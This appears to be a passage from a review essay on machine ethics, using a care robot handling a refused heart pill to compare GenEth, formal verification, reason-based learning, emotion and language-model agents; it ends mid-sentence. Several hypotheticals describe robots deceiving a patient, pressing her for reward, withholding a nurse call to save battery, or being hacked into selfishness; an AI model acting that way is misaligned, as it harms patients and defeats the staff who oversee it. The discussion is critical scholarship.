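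To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions from four domains, one of which was medication reminding. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. Disagreement was greatest in the domain where a health worker must decide whether to try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is close to the care robot's problem. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

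### Who decides the scores?

The ethicists' principle takes the scores as given, so much of the moral judgement happens before the robot uses it. For instance, someone had to decide that reminding the patient later about her heart medicine scores −1 on avoiding harm. With that score, the robot notifies the nurse. If the score were 0, the two options would tie, and if it were 1, the robot would choose the reminder, even though the principle hadn't changed.

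A doctor could set that score with some confidence, because it depends mainly on what happens when a dose is late. Scores for autonomy are harder to set, because the hospital and the patient may disagree about them, and more precise scores would not settle the disagreement. The hospital may see calling the nurse as a minor intrusion, while a patient who asked the robot to keep the refusal private may see it as a serious betrayal.

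Adding duties makes the principle more sensitive but harder to review. With five duties there would be 3,125 profiles and 9,765,625 pairs. A computer could still check every pair, but an ethics committee couldn't read them all and would have to specify what to look for, such as any pair in which the robot gives up a large amount of autonomy for a small gain in safety.

### Proving what a program will do

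A care robot also receives new information, starts plans and sometimes abandons them, so engineers need to check how it acts over time as well as how it makes isolated comparisons. Formal verification is a mathematical check that a system meets a stated requirement. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have applied it to agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions, known as BDI agents. A care robot of this kind might believe that the patient has refused her pill, want her to take it today, and intend to ask again at two o'clock. The terms come from a theory of human practical reasoning, but they are useful here because they make the program's choices explicit, whether or not people reason that way.

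*Model checking* examines every way a program could run, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. Engineers often apply model checking to a simplified model of the system. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) instead describes checking the program the agent will use, which is possible only if the checker can determine every way that program could run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same approach for robots in dangerous places. Because the checking is done in advance, it doesn't slow the agent down.

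Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a robot that must keep a person away from danger. A planner suggests places where the robot could intercept her, and a separate program, the governor, ranks these tasks by Asimov's laws: protect humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order. The researchers used these laws as a test code despite their well-known faults. Under each law, one task can be better than another, worse, or equal. Three tasks form three pairs, so comparing each pair under all three laws gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of results.

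The checker searched the possible combinations and found that the governor broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a similar result for ETHAN, a BDI agent that ranks plans by the ethical principles they would violate. Model checking showed that ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other options were worse. ETHAN ranked plans this way only in exceptional circumstances, on the assumption that earlier testing or verification had made its ordinary behaviour ethical.

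This is much stronger evidence than a demonstration of a robot behaving well a few times. No agent in Hajdas's review had a comparable guarantee. But Dennis and Fisher stress that they proved only that the governor followed its ethical preferences, not that those preferences matched anyone's values.

Their best example of the difference is a smart home that would not tell people to evacuate. It used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The home could turn on the lights, tell people to leave, do both or do neither. Its designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and 10 to people being safe. Turning on the lights and evacuating people during a fire at night would therefore have a total value of 9.

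The home nevertheless ruled this out. The lights had to be on for people to see and leave, so using electricity, a bad effect, was a means to their safety. The reasoner applied the principle correctly, but its designers had built the model it was given badly. They later came to favour treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, so that it would no longer be a means to the evacuation.

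Dennis and Fisher use this story to show that people can approve a set of values without seeing what follows from it. They propose also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the home evacuates in a fire whatever the time of day. A care robot would need the same checks. If its designers assigned a small penalty to interrupting the nurse and modelled the interruption as the means of getting her to the bedside, the robot might never call her, however ill the patient was.

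Verification is also limited because a proof about what an agent believes does not show that the belief is true. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example of the property that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal. Engineers might prove that the care robot calls the nurse whenever it believes a patient has refused her heart medicine, but the proof would not help a patient whose refusal the robot misheard as agreement.

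*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses another formal method, Petri nets, to check models of risk-based ethical decisions. Petri nets represent a system's states and the events that change them. Formal methods work best when the agent's rules are explicit. Dennis and Fisher say that formal verification of purely learned behaviour may be beyond current capabilities, although engineers can still test it.

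### Morality without a model of the mind

Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, defends simpler agents on philosophical grounds. The defence rests on *computational rationality*, which means choosing the action with the best expected result, allowing for the time and computation needed to find it. Suppose the right choice for a patient is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If ten more seconds checking her records would raise the robot's chance of being right from 90% to 95%, the expected gain would be 0.5. The robot should keep checking only if the expected harm from the delay is less than that.

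Mabaso argues that rationality of this kind is sufficient for artificial moral agency:

1. An artificial moral agent must respond to its surroundings, change its own state without outside prompting, and adapt its behaviour through experience.
2. A computer can meet all these requirements without consciousness or emotion.
3. Moral decisions present an agent with limits on time, information and computing power, as other decisions do.
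4. So moral decision making is a special case of computational rationality, and engineers can use the same methods for it.

The requirements come from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who focus on what an agent does, at a suitable level of description, rather than what it is made of. Kenneth Himma objects that a rattlesnake would then qualify as a moral agent, since it responds to its surroundings, acts on its own and seems to learn. Mabaso replies that a rattlesnake cannot learn moral values. This seems right, but the ability to learn moral values is not one of the original requirements, and it covers most of what anyone would want to know about a moral agent.

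Mabaso's proposed agent has a component that decides how long to deliberate and which ethical framework to use. It can learn from feedback and must be able to explain its performance to people. Mabaso classes LIDA as a stronger project because it models capacities such as consciousness and emotion, but borrows its idea that an agent needs a suitable amount of time to deliberate.

Mabaso judges such an agent by whether it meets the community's expectations of moral behaviour. This makes success easier to measure, but it tests whether the agent judges as people do more than whether it acts well. For example, a community might expect a care robot to obey relatives and ignore the patient. Mabaso shows that an agent can make decisions about moral matters without a humanlike mind, but a standard for good decisions has to come from elsewhere.

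Mabaso also accepts that the design suits narrow settings in which the agent can get the information it needs, such as health care robots or self-driving cars. But it would struggle with abstract moral ideas. Most people agree that lying is usually wrong, but Mabaso asks how the agent would know what lying is. For example, if a patient refused her pill and a robot told her it was a sweet, the robot might improve its record of doses taken without recognising that it had deceived her.

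### Giving reasons to an agent that learns

A robot that learns from rewards may learn to do its job well but learn the wrong morality. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz tries to keep the advantages of learning while making the agent's moral reasons explicit. Her simulated agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may knock people off the bridge into the river, and anyone who falls in will drown unless the agent rescues them.

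The agent's reasoning unit contains *default rules*, which apply unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule obliges the agent to rescue anyone in the water, and another obliges it not to push anyone off the bridge. The agent can also learn which obligation takes priority when it cannot fulfil both. Other components then carry out the obligations. A *shield* can block actions that would push someone off the bridge, while a neural network trained with rewards can learn how to reach a drowning person.

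The agent learns its rules from a *moral judge*, who could be a group of people affected by the system. If the agent walks past someone in the water, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the missing rule. For a care robot, a nurse might point out that a patient's reported dizziness was a reason to call for help. The robot could then apply the new rule to other patients, and an engineer could read it. Dennis and Fisher note that existing verification techniques can apply when a hybrid system learns explicit rules like these. These techniques would not automatically extend to the neural network that carries out the rescue.

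Dargasz built a prototype, and in initial tests it learned from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred. She also compared it with an agent that treats moral and practical goals as separate rewards, and considered the results promising but noted several limitations. The feedback came from a program with rules of its own, so the tests show that the agent can learn moral rules someone has already written down, which is easier than learning from people who disagree or change their minds.

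How well the agent behaves also depends on the judge. Dargasz suggests that if the agent learned to put rescue first, it might justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would reject that priority. The architecture lets people see and correct it, which is an advantage over a single reward that mixes everything together, but it doesn't determine whether the priority is right.

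### Do most machines need safety instead?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, want something simpler still. They argue that most machines in morally important settings need to be safe and have no need of moral reasoning. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people. If a machine is too unpredictable for some setting, people can keep it out. Nobody knows which move the Go program AlphaGo will make next, but this causes no moral problem because all it can do is play Go.

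Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between putting a machine in a morally charged situation and delegating a moral role to it. For example, Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but a human operator makes the decision. They also doubt that designers know what a good robot would do. If an elderly man asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, bringing it contributes to a poor choice about his health, but refusing restricts his freedom. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills until machine ethicists provide better reasons for their project.

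*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects individual replies from several machine ethicists and commentators. Susan and Michael Anderson reply that ethics covers more than preventing harm. For example, a robot looking after a child might rightly push him over, hurting him slightly, to stop him running in front of a car. They agree that people should stay involved where the ethics is disputed, and they want to hold designers and builders responsible for what the machine does.

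Fabio Fossa challenges the Corti example because Corti advises a person and so isn't an autonomous agent. If engineers fully automate an operator's task that calls for moral judgement, they hand over the moral role too. They could program the machine to stop whenever a moral question arises, but then it would no longer work autonomously. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that deciding not to act also has moral significance. A care robot that stopped whenever a patient refused her medicine would still leave her without it.

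Adam Poulsen proposes combining safety with limited moral choice. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, out of respect for her independence, but takes back control if she is about to hit something. A care robot could follow the same priorities. Fixed limits would prevent it from forcing a pill on anyone, and within them it could adapt its reminders to what each patient values.

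Other respondents concede more to the critics. Alejandro Rosas thinks that designers can program today's health care robots with rules connecting facts to actions, so only the programmers need moral principles. He makes an exception for a robot meant to make patients feel cared for, which might have to imitate emotions and adjust them to the situation. Alan Winfield agrees that explicit moral agents are not inevitable. In 2019 he said that only a handful existed, all laboratory prototypes, so he considered the call for a moratorium premature.

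Fossa's reply shows that someone must deal with the moral side of an automated task, but the robot need not do so while running. An engineer could apply the three-duty principle to every medicine in advance and store the results in a lookup table. In a narrow job, safety engineering and explicit moral reasoning can lead to the same machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that restricting the setting often removes the machine's need for moral reasoning, but designers must make moral judgements when they choose the restrictions.

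### What the robot must know first

A stored table fails in unexpected situations because nobody has filled in an entry for them. Ben Byford argues that a moral agent might do better in such cases than a merely safe machine, since it could do something useful instead of nothing. A duty-based robot can apply its principle to a new medicine once it has scores for each option, but it cannot take account of a consideration that its scheme leaves out. If a patient refuses her pill because she is fasting for religious reasons, a robot with three duties might treat this as an ordinary refusal, or give her autonomy a higher score without understanding that she would accept the pill after sunset.

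Rautenbach and Keet estimate that an agent could need millions of pieces of data per person to record in detail the moral views of the people it affects. They propose instead storing a compact model of each person's or organisation's ethical theory, which would take a few kilobytes. They modelled utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and divine command theory so that an agent could switch between them.

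This makes the agent more flexible, but a person's moral theory often doesn't supply the important facts. Rautenbach and Keet discuss Mia, an alcoholic who is already very drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. The robot reasons on Mia's behalf, but even if it knew that she was an egoist, it would still need to know whether another drink was in her interest, how much she had already had and what her injury prevented her from doing. It might also matter whether she had asked the robot when she was sober to refuse such requests.

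The care robot needs similar knowledge before it can compare its duties. To score respect for autonomy, it has to judge whether the patient understands what she is refusing, and it may be only 70% sure that she does. GenEth's whole-number scores cannot represent this uncertainty. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to other parts of the system, which must work out the current score for each feature.

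Wallach's objection to moral add-ons has some force here, but a simple principle can rely on abilities that aren't humanlike. A barcode scanner can identify the pill more reliably than a person can by sight, and a dispenser can count doses without humanlike memory. Judging whether a frightened or confused patient understands her refusal is much harder, and the simplest reliable design for that task may ask the nurse.

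## Should an artificial agent have human emotions, motives and weaknesses?

A robot that has to judge whether a frightened patient understands her refusal of a pill might do better if its psychology were more like a human's. But people also favour their friends, put themselves first and fail to live up to their own values, and a faithful copy of human moral psychology would include these weaknesses. The patient would not benefit from a robot that could resent her for refusing or favour another patient.

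Wallach and colleagues, who design humanlike agents, accept in *Consciousness and Ethics* that an agent inspired by LIDA could act on a strong impulse and overlook what others need, much as people do. Such faults belong in a model meant to explain people, but a designer who wants an agent to act well needs a reason to include them.

### How loosely virtue hangs together

People's values are a poor guide to their conduct. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* (Watts, 2024) describes a classic study by Hartshorne and May, who found only very weak correlations between children's truthfulness at home and at school. Guilt also has little connection with behaviour, since people can feel terrible about what they do and keep doing it. In the general population, knowing about ethics hardly correlates with other aspects of morality. Many bystanders who fail to help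 someone in a crisis believe they are the kind of person who would.

Watts points out that a humanlike model of virtue would have to reproduce the gap between people's values and their behaviour. Such a care robot could rank respecting patients' refusals among its highest values and still ignore a refusal on a busy morning. He allows that a computer might be virtuous in a different way, by always acting on its values, and that some people would think this better. He leaves that possibility aside because his project is to understand human virtue.

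Watts explains the gap with Philip Barnard's architecture, Interacting Cognitive Subsystems, which has nine subsystems, two of them central. One central subsystem is conceptual and can make a commitment, such as a New Year's resolution. The other is intuitive, bodily and emotional, and people rely on it more when stressed or short of time. Either can produce behaviour, so they can pull a person in opposite directions. Watts proposes that consistent virtue requires the two to work together, which takes a long education. A person first makes a commitment conceptually, and it slowly reaches the intuitive subsystem. He calls this a preliminary sketch, and nobody has fully implemented the architecture.

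If Watts is right, an engineer can't remove the gap between principles and conduct from an otherwise humanlike mind, because it comes from having two central subsystems that must learn to cooperate. An engineer who copied both subsystems would also have to educate the robot, or accept that it won't reliably act on its good principles.

### From "people judge so" to "this is right"

Suppose a survey found that most people think a nurse may trick a confused patient into taking her medicine. It would not follow that a nurse or a robot may do so. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that people's judgements on such matters are usually correct. As Wallach and colleagues acknowledge, moral philosophers have long held that facts about moral psychology do not settle what people ought to do.

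The philosopher W. D. Ross supplied one version of the missing premise by treating the convictions of thoughtful, educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. The Andersons relied on this idea when they trained their programs on ethicists' verdicts. Someone could instead argue that a machine should follow the standards of the people who live with it, whether or not those standards are correct. This is a claim about who is entitled to decide, so it would not support copying the judgements of people the machine never affects.

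How plausible the premise is also depends on what morality is. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) contrast moral realists, who think that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, with antirealists, who think that people project morality onto a neutral world. A realist can hope for an AI that works like a microscope and detects moral facts that people miss. Such an AI might, for example, be free of scope insensitivity, the tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. They think an antirealist can expect only an AI that simulates human moral judgement, flaws included, and they compare this AI to a weather-forecasting model. It could accurately predict how a patient's relatives would react to a decision, even if the relatives were being unreasonable.

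The problem with the moral microscope is that people could check its answers only against their own principles and considered judgements, so human judgement would still be the test. But this doesn't make all human judgements equally good. Someone who finds that her sympathy for a patient depended on his accent may well reject her first reaction, and an antirealist can take her revised judgement as seriously as a realist can. Neither realism nor antirealism gives a designer a reason to copy the first reaction.

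### Rules without intuition

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim proposed doing without moral intuitions altogether. They object to the Andersons' method, arguing that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant features of a situation can change people's intuitions. They also find it odd to rely on intuition when a main reason for building machines such as self-driving cars is that people make mistakes. And a program that learns from ethicists is no help where ethicists disagree, although the machine still has to act.

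Their evidence against professional ethicists is weaker. They cite a review to show that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, but admit in a note that it compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. If Watts is right that knowledge of ethics hardly correlates with conduct, an ethicist who behaves badly might still have good judgement.

Hooker and Kim start from the idea that every action is based on reasons and so has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They call this conditional an *action plan*. It must state the agent's real reasons as generally as possible. For instance, an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss would probably also use it when late to collect his children. His real reason is therefore that being on time is important, and the plan should not mention his boss. An action plan then has to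 pass three tests.

The first is the generalisation principle. The agent must be able to believe, without being irrational, that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. In a slightly simplified notation, a plan to do A for reasons C passes only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

Here C(a) means the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means a acts. The last part means everyone to whom the reasons apply adopts the same plan. P means all this is physically possible, and ◇ means the agent can rationally believe it. Someone who steals a watch because she wants one and can get away with it fails the test, because if everyone in her position did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and she could no longer get away with it.

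The principle gives a care robot a reason not to tell a patient that her pill is a sweet. If every carer lied whenever lying would get a patient to take a pill, patients would stop believing carers, and the lie would no longer work. However, a patient with severe memory loss might still believe the lie, so the principle may fail to protect her.

The second test, joint autonomy, forbids plans that interfere with other people's action plans. If a woman has decided to cross an empty street and someone drags her back, he violates her autonomy. If a car is coming that she hasn't noticed, pulling her back doesn't violate it, because she planned to cross only when the road was clear. Interference to which she has given informed consent doesn't violate her autonomy either.

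The third test is utilitarian. Among the plans that pass the first two, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any other. Because this test comes last, benefits cannot justify a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gained one point, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This assumes that the system adds up benefits across people. GenEth's principles instead set minimum differences on each duty, but somebody would still have to decide how to score ten thousand small benefits.

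Hooker and Kim then return to the refused medicine. In the Andersons' example, a late dose would do no harm, but an on-time dose would make the patient slightly more comfortable. The Andersons assume that the system should not notify the overseer, since that would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but a preference is not an action plan, and notifying the overseer does not stop her from doing anything. Since notifying also has the higher expected utility, it passes all three tests.

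They next suppose that the patient would lose a privilege she plans to use if the machine made a report. The machine may then notify the overseer only if the patient has given informed consent. Staff would have to make sure she understood the consequences, preferably by talking to her rather than handing her a pile of forms, and she would need a realistic alternative to agreeing.

This reasoning is explicit, and a machine that followed it could cite its reasons. But Hooker and Kim's claim to have removed all reliance on moral intuition is doubtful. The case of the manager works as an objection only for readers who already think it wrong to imprison her. The medicine case also depends on the description of the patient's plan. If she intended to tell her doctor herself on Friday, an immediate report might interfere with that plan after all. The principle also gives the least protection to very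 confused patients, because interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not count as violating autonomy. Hooker and Kim do allow that coercion may be wrong for other reasons.

They accept that human programmers must still identify the action plans and apply the principles. In their view, the programmer is the moral agent, and the machine only carries out rules that she can ethically give it. Such a machine needs no emotions or motives of its own, provided somebody has anticipated the reasons that will matter.

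### What emotion does for a moral agent

The best case for emotion is that nobody can anticipate every reason an agent may need to consider. Allen, in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent short of time must be disposed to react acceptably before it has finished thinking. Emotions can direct its attention to what matters, as concern does in the LIDA architecture. Afterwards, pride, regret and shame can strengthen or weaken its dispositions. But Allen adds that a reasoned determination to live up to a principle can also do this, so an agent might correct itself without anything like shame.

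Other people's emotions are also evidence about how a robot has acted. If a robot makes someone angry or sad, Allen says, it needs to re-evaluate what it did, although it should not always give way. A patient's anger might mean that the robot has misunderstood her, or only that she dislikes hearing about her blood pressure. The robot can use such evidence without being able to get angry itself. Allen also sees a danger in robots that imitate emotion. A sad person who sees a robot make a sad face may assume that it has more empathy than it does, and rely on it for help that it cannot give.

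Wallach and colleagues propose that consciousness has a functional role in most, if not all, moral decisions. They count a choice as moral if thinking about its effects on others influences it, which includes many everyday choices. Wallach has suggested that consciousness evolved partly to deal with situations that no habit or instinct fits. For example, an animal that sees a predator in the distance might evaluate this ambiguous information instead of simply running away. She might keep watching, notice that the predator has just eaten, and go back to feeding her young.

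The argument supports giving an agent some way to focus on a puzzling situation, combine what it knows and try out responses. It gives much less support to the idea that the agent must feel anything. Its conclusion is also partly built into the model, because LIDA's ordinary choices all follow a broadcast that counts as functionally conscious. An agent that made good decisions with a different control system would be a counterexample.

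Wallach and colleagues take seriously Steve Torrance's stronger view that only biological organisms can be sentient and that moral agency requires an empathy rooted in feeling. If Torrance is right, they say, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy". A robot with deductive empathy might infer that a patient is frightened and slow down, without sharing her fear. That could be enough in the pill example, though perhaps not for a patient who wants company while she waits for bad news.

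### Must a moral agent be open to temptation?

According to Anderson and Anderson (2011), Drew McDermott sets a different requirement, that an agent must be able to experience ethical dilemmas in order to act ethically. He takes temptation as the model of such a dilemma, in which a person knows what is right but her own interest, or that of someone she cares about, inclines her to do something else. McDermott links these dilemmas to the peculiar architecture of the human brain. A machine would seem unable to experience them, so on this view it could not act ethically, however well it treated people.

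Allen acknowledges that some theorists see the conflict between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency, but objects that this assumes a psychology artificial agents may not have. He does not mention McDermott, but the objection applies directly to McDermott's view. McDermott may be right that someone who overcomes temptation has achieved something an untempted machine has not. But for the patient, a carer who never wants to skip her round is at least as good as one who wants to every day and resists.

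Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* describes a robot with no such conflict. A single function determines the robot's actions from their predicted outcomes. In the ethical version, the function counts only the outcomes for the human, so the robot cannot be selfish. If the function counts only the robot's own outcomes, the same robot becomes competitive, and if it reverses the value of the outcomes for the human, the robot becomes aggressive. A hacker could make the ethical robot selfish by changing the function, so the article recommends securing the robot's ethics against tampering.

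It would be strange to try to make a robot safer by giving it self-interest that it must learn to resist. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) warns that a self-interested robot would protect itself before it helped people or kept them from harm, which reverses the order of Asimov's laws. For example, a care robot that put its own battery first would have a motive to save power by not calling the nurse.

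However, something like temptation may arise without selfishness. A robot that is rewarded each time a patient takes a dose has an incentive to press a reluctant patient, even if it also has a rule about respecting refusals. Bello and Bridewell's point about self-control applies here, because the robot needs a way to keep to the rule when breaking it would earn the reward. Its designers can provide this self-control without giving the robot a survival drive, and they could also change the reward.

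Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent can make a moral judgement if it doesn't care about the result. Frank and Klincewicz explain that *internalists* think a genuine moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. On this view, a psychopath who can tell right from wrong but doesn't care isn't making genuine moral judgements. *Externalists* think the psychopath's judgements are genuine. Frank and Klincewicz consider the externalist position easier to implement, though that doesn't make it true. In practice, the care robot's verdict must reliably control what it does, and ordinary software can ensure this whether or not an internalist would call the link motivation.

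### Believable characters

Emotion may still make an agent seem more human. Headleand (2016) tested this in a Bangor University doctoral thesis, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, using simulated crowds fleeing a danger towards several exits. Egoists went straight for an exit, often blocked it, and ignored the injured. Altruists let others pass and went back to help. Utilitarians helped when they were doing well and the group was doing badly. They sometimes set off towards an injured character, then turned back to the exit.

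In the first experiment, 51 people watched each kind of crowd with and without a component that simulated emotional states. They tried to identify each crowd's ethical outlook, rated its believability from 1 to 5, and ranked all six versions. The table gives average ratings, calculated from Headleand's totals.

| Characters | Without emotion | With emotion | Viewers who ranked either version most believable |
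|---|---|---|---|
| Egoists | 3.2 | 3.8 | 29 |
| Utilitarians | 2.9 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Altruists | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2 |

Emotion raised believability ratings by about 17% overall but made almost no difference to whether viewers recognised the characters' ethics, which they did correctly 66% of the time with emotion and 65% without. Few viewers left comments, but some found the characters without emotion robotic, and one called them "too purposeful". Another noticed that the emotional characters took time to decide, so random hesitation might have raised believability nearly as much, but the experiment did not test this.

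A second experiment, with 78 viewers, added characters that had neither ethics nor emotion. Viewers rated these by far the least believable, at 1.9 on average, and again rated the egoists highest, at 3.9. Some viewers confused these two types, apparently because they didn't regard looking after oneself as an ethical outlook.

The most believable characters were the ones that left the injured behind. One viewer criticised the altruists as unrealistic because they failed to protect themselves, though the same behaviour might be praised in a rescue worker. Headleand wanted convincing virtual people and adjusted the characters to resemble footage of real events, so the result was a success for that purpose. But a hospital that chose a care robot for its believability could end up with one that hesitates as a person might, then goes to recharge instead of helping.

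### Choosing which parts to copy

Many designers would rather copy a few useful mechanisms than a whole mind. Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, outlines an architecture inspired by research on human morality. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) describe a project on robots that must reconcile the different answers that follow from Kantianism, utilitarianism and Ross's duties. The robot's context and its "moral emotional state" help determine which action is correct. Both proposals leave designers to decide which human responses to include and to justify their decision, for example if they let guilt but not resentment influence the robot's choices.

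The purpose of morality could guide the choice of which human traits to include, as in Leben's proposal. Kuipers (2020) describes ethics as beliefs that a society passes on to encourage positive-sum interactions, in which the participants gain more than they lose. Ethical behaviour is then a "nonobvious self-interest", because individuals benefit when their society thrives. By this standard, a designer might keep sympathy and leave out spite. But loyalty to one's own group can also help a society thrive, at the expense of outsiders, and a dying patient may have little to offer in return for her care. Even if ethics developed to promote cooperation, that alone would not show that a robot should do whatever promotes it.

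Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, suggests keeping the description of people and the standard for good conduct apart within one agent. The design relies on *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking, and develops through five models:

- M0 specifies how the agent ought to decide, without biases.
- M1 simulates a biased decision maker that fails to correct itself.
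- M2 has the same biases, but monitors its reasoning, compares it with M0 and makes corrections.
- M3 uses this ability to advise another simulated agent.
- M4 advises a person.

Kennedy describes a manager who respects her employees but has to decide quickly about redundancies. She gives too much weight to what other managers have just said in a meeting and forgets the people who were not there. An M3 agent could tell a simulated version of her that it first preferred the same option, then noticed that it had decided on impulse and overlooked relevant information. On a hospital ward, an M4 agent might remind a busy nurse about the quiet patient who refused her heart medicine while another patient was shouting.

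The adviser needs a realistic model of human weakness because it has to predict where people will go wrong. The case for M2 is less clear, since an engineer who can specify M0 might just build that. Kennedy answers that an agent has to behave well under realistic conditions, and that some biases and shortcuts are useful when time is short and small errors do little harm. M2 need not follow M0's steps exactly as long as it meets the same requirements. A care robot might sensibly use such shortcuts, but it would be perverse to give it a bias against quiet patients just so that it could correct the bias. Kennedy presents a research roadmap, not a finished system, so it is still unknown whether the corrections would work reliably.

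Kennedy wants the norms in M0 to come from a democratic process in which the people concerned take part, and warns against learning values from people's general behaviour and writing, because these often contradict their ethical values. Participation gives the norms some legitimacy, but the participants can be partial too. If the nurses and relatives set the rules and the patients are too ill to attend, the robot may favour the nurses and relatives over the patients.

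Once designers have agreed on a standard, they can test whether a human mechanism helps to meet it. Headleand's method of running the same characters with and without emotion would suit a care robot, with a different measure of success. Researchers could switch the robot's simulated concern on and off, and count how often it noticed that a patient was frightened and how often it pressed her after she had clearly refused. If concern made the robot better at noticing fear but more likely to press, they might let concern direct the robot's attention but not influence its final choice.

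## Do language models make a designed humanlike architecture unnecessary?

A designer who lets simulated concern guide a robot's attention chooses exactly how much human psychology to give the robot. Nobody makes such choices for a large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text written by people. The model picks up human ways of talking about duty, blame and kindness because they are in the text. This makes it a third option, besides a humanlike architecture and a short list of duties. When Wallach and colleagues called human cognition the only available model for moral decision making, engineers could copy people only through some theory of how their minds work. They can now train a language model on what people have written, without such a theory.

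### Learning morality from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, it predicts the next token in billions of passages, and the training procedure adjusts its internal weights to make the correct token more probable. Suppose one passage reads, "The nurse told him the pill was a sweet, and when he found out he felt". A model that assigns "betrayed" a higher probability than "refreshed" will predict such passages better than one that assigns both words the same probability. Over the course of training, the weights come to reflect how people react to lies, broken promises and rescues, although nobody has given the model rules for these.

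*Post-training* then turns this *base model* into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as text that mimics the justifications people give for their moral views, but leaves open whether the training also creates a distinct moral pathway inside the model.

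Training on text supplies much of the background knowledge that simpler designs lack. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of lying and of religious fasting, and could probably work out that a fasting patient would accept her pill after sunset. But its training text also includes excuses, insults and propaganda, so Kennedy's warning about learning values from people's writing applies here. Post-training can correct only the faults that developers notice.

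Text mostly records people's verdicts and the reasons they give, and much less of the mental activity that produced them. So there is good reason to expect some behavioural realism from a language model, but process realism would need separate evidence.

### The machinery around the model

A care robot needs more than a language model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that controls how the agent uses the model. The harness writes the prompts, tracks the task's state, calls tools and processes the model's answers. It repeats a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done.

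When the patient refuses her pill, the harness might put her words, the dosing schedule and yesterday's notes into a prompt. The model proposes a reminder after lunch, and the harness sets an alarm. After lunch, the harness sends a new prompt that includes the result. The model retains nothing between the two calls, so the second prompt can include the morning's refusal only if the harness has stored it.

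This arrangement resembles the LIDA cycle quite closely in the jobs it covers:

| Job | LIDA | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the current situation | A model of the situation in working memory | The prompt |
| Bring back past events | Episodic memory, cued by what the agent perceives | Stored notes, retrieved by a search |
| Choose an action | Templates that match the broadcast | A tool call written by the model |
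| Learn from the result | Changes in the activation of templates | New notes, or further training |

The resemblance is not strong evidence that the agent thinks like a person. Any agent that works for days in a changing place has to do these jobs, and engineers will replace a memory module with a cheaper one if it works as well. On Ron Sun's strict view of cognitive architectures, the modules would have to model the processes behind human memory and planning, and most harnesses aren't meant to. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's warning about parts added by hand also applies, since a single line in the harness may be the reason a language-model robot never forces a pill on anyone.

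### Directions for care and loyalty

Researchers can look for humanlike structure inside language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether humanlike verdicts come from organised moral concepts or from superficial imitation. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, to study 14 open models (seven base models and their post-trained versions).

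At each layer of a network, the model's state is a long list of numbers. Yu and colleagues took about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, along with a control set about breaches of mere convention, and recorded the state at the end of each scenario. The direction for care is the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1:

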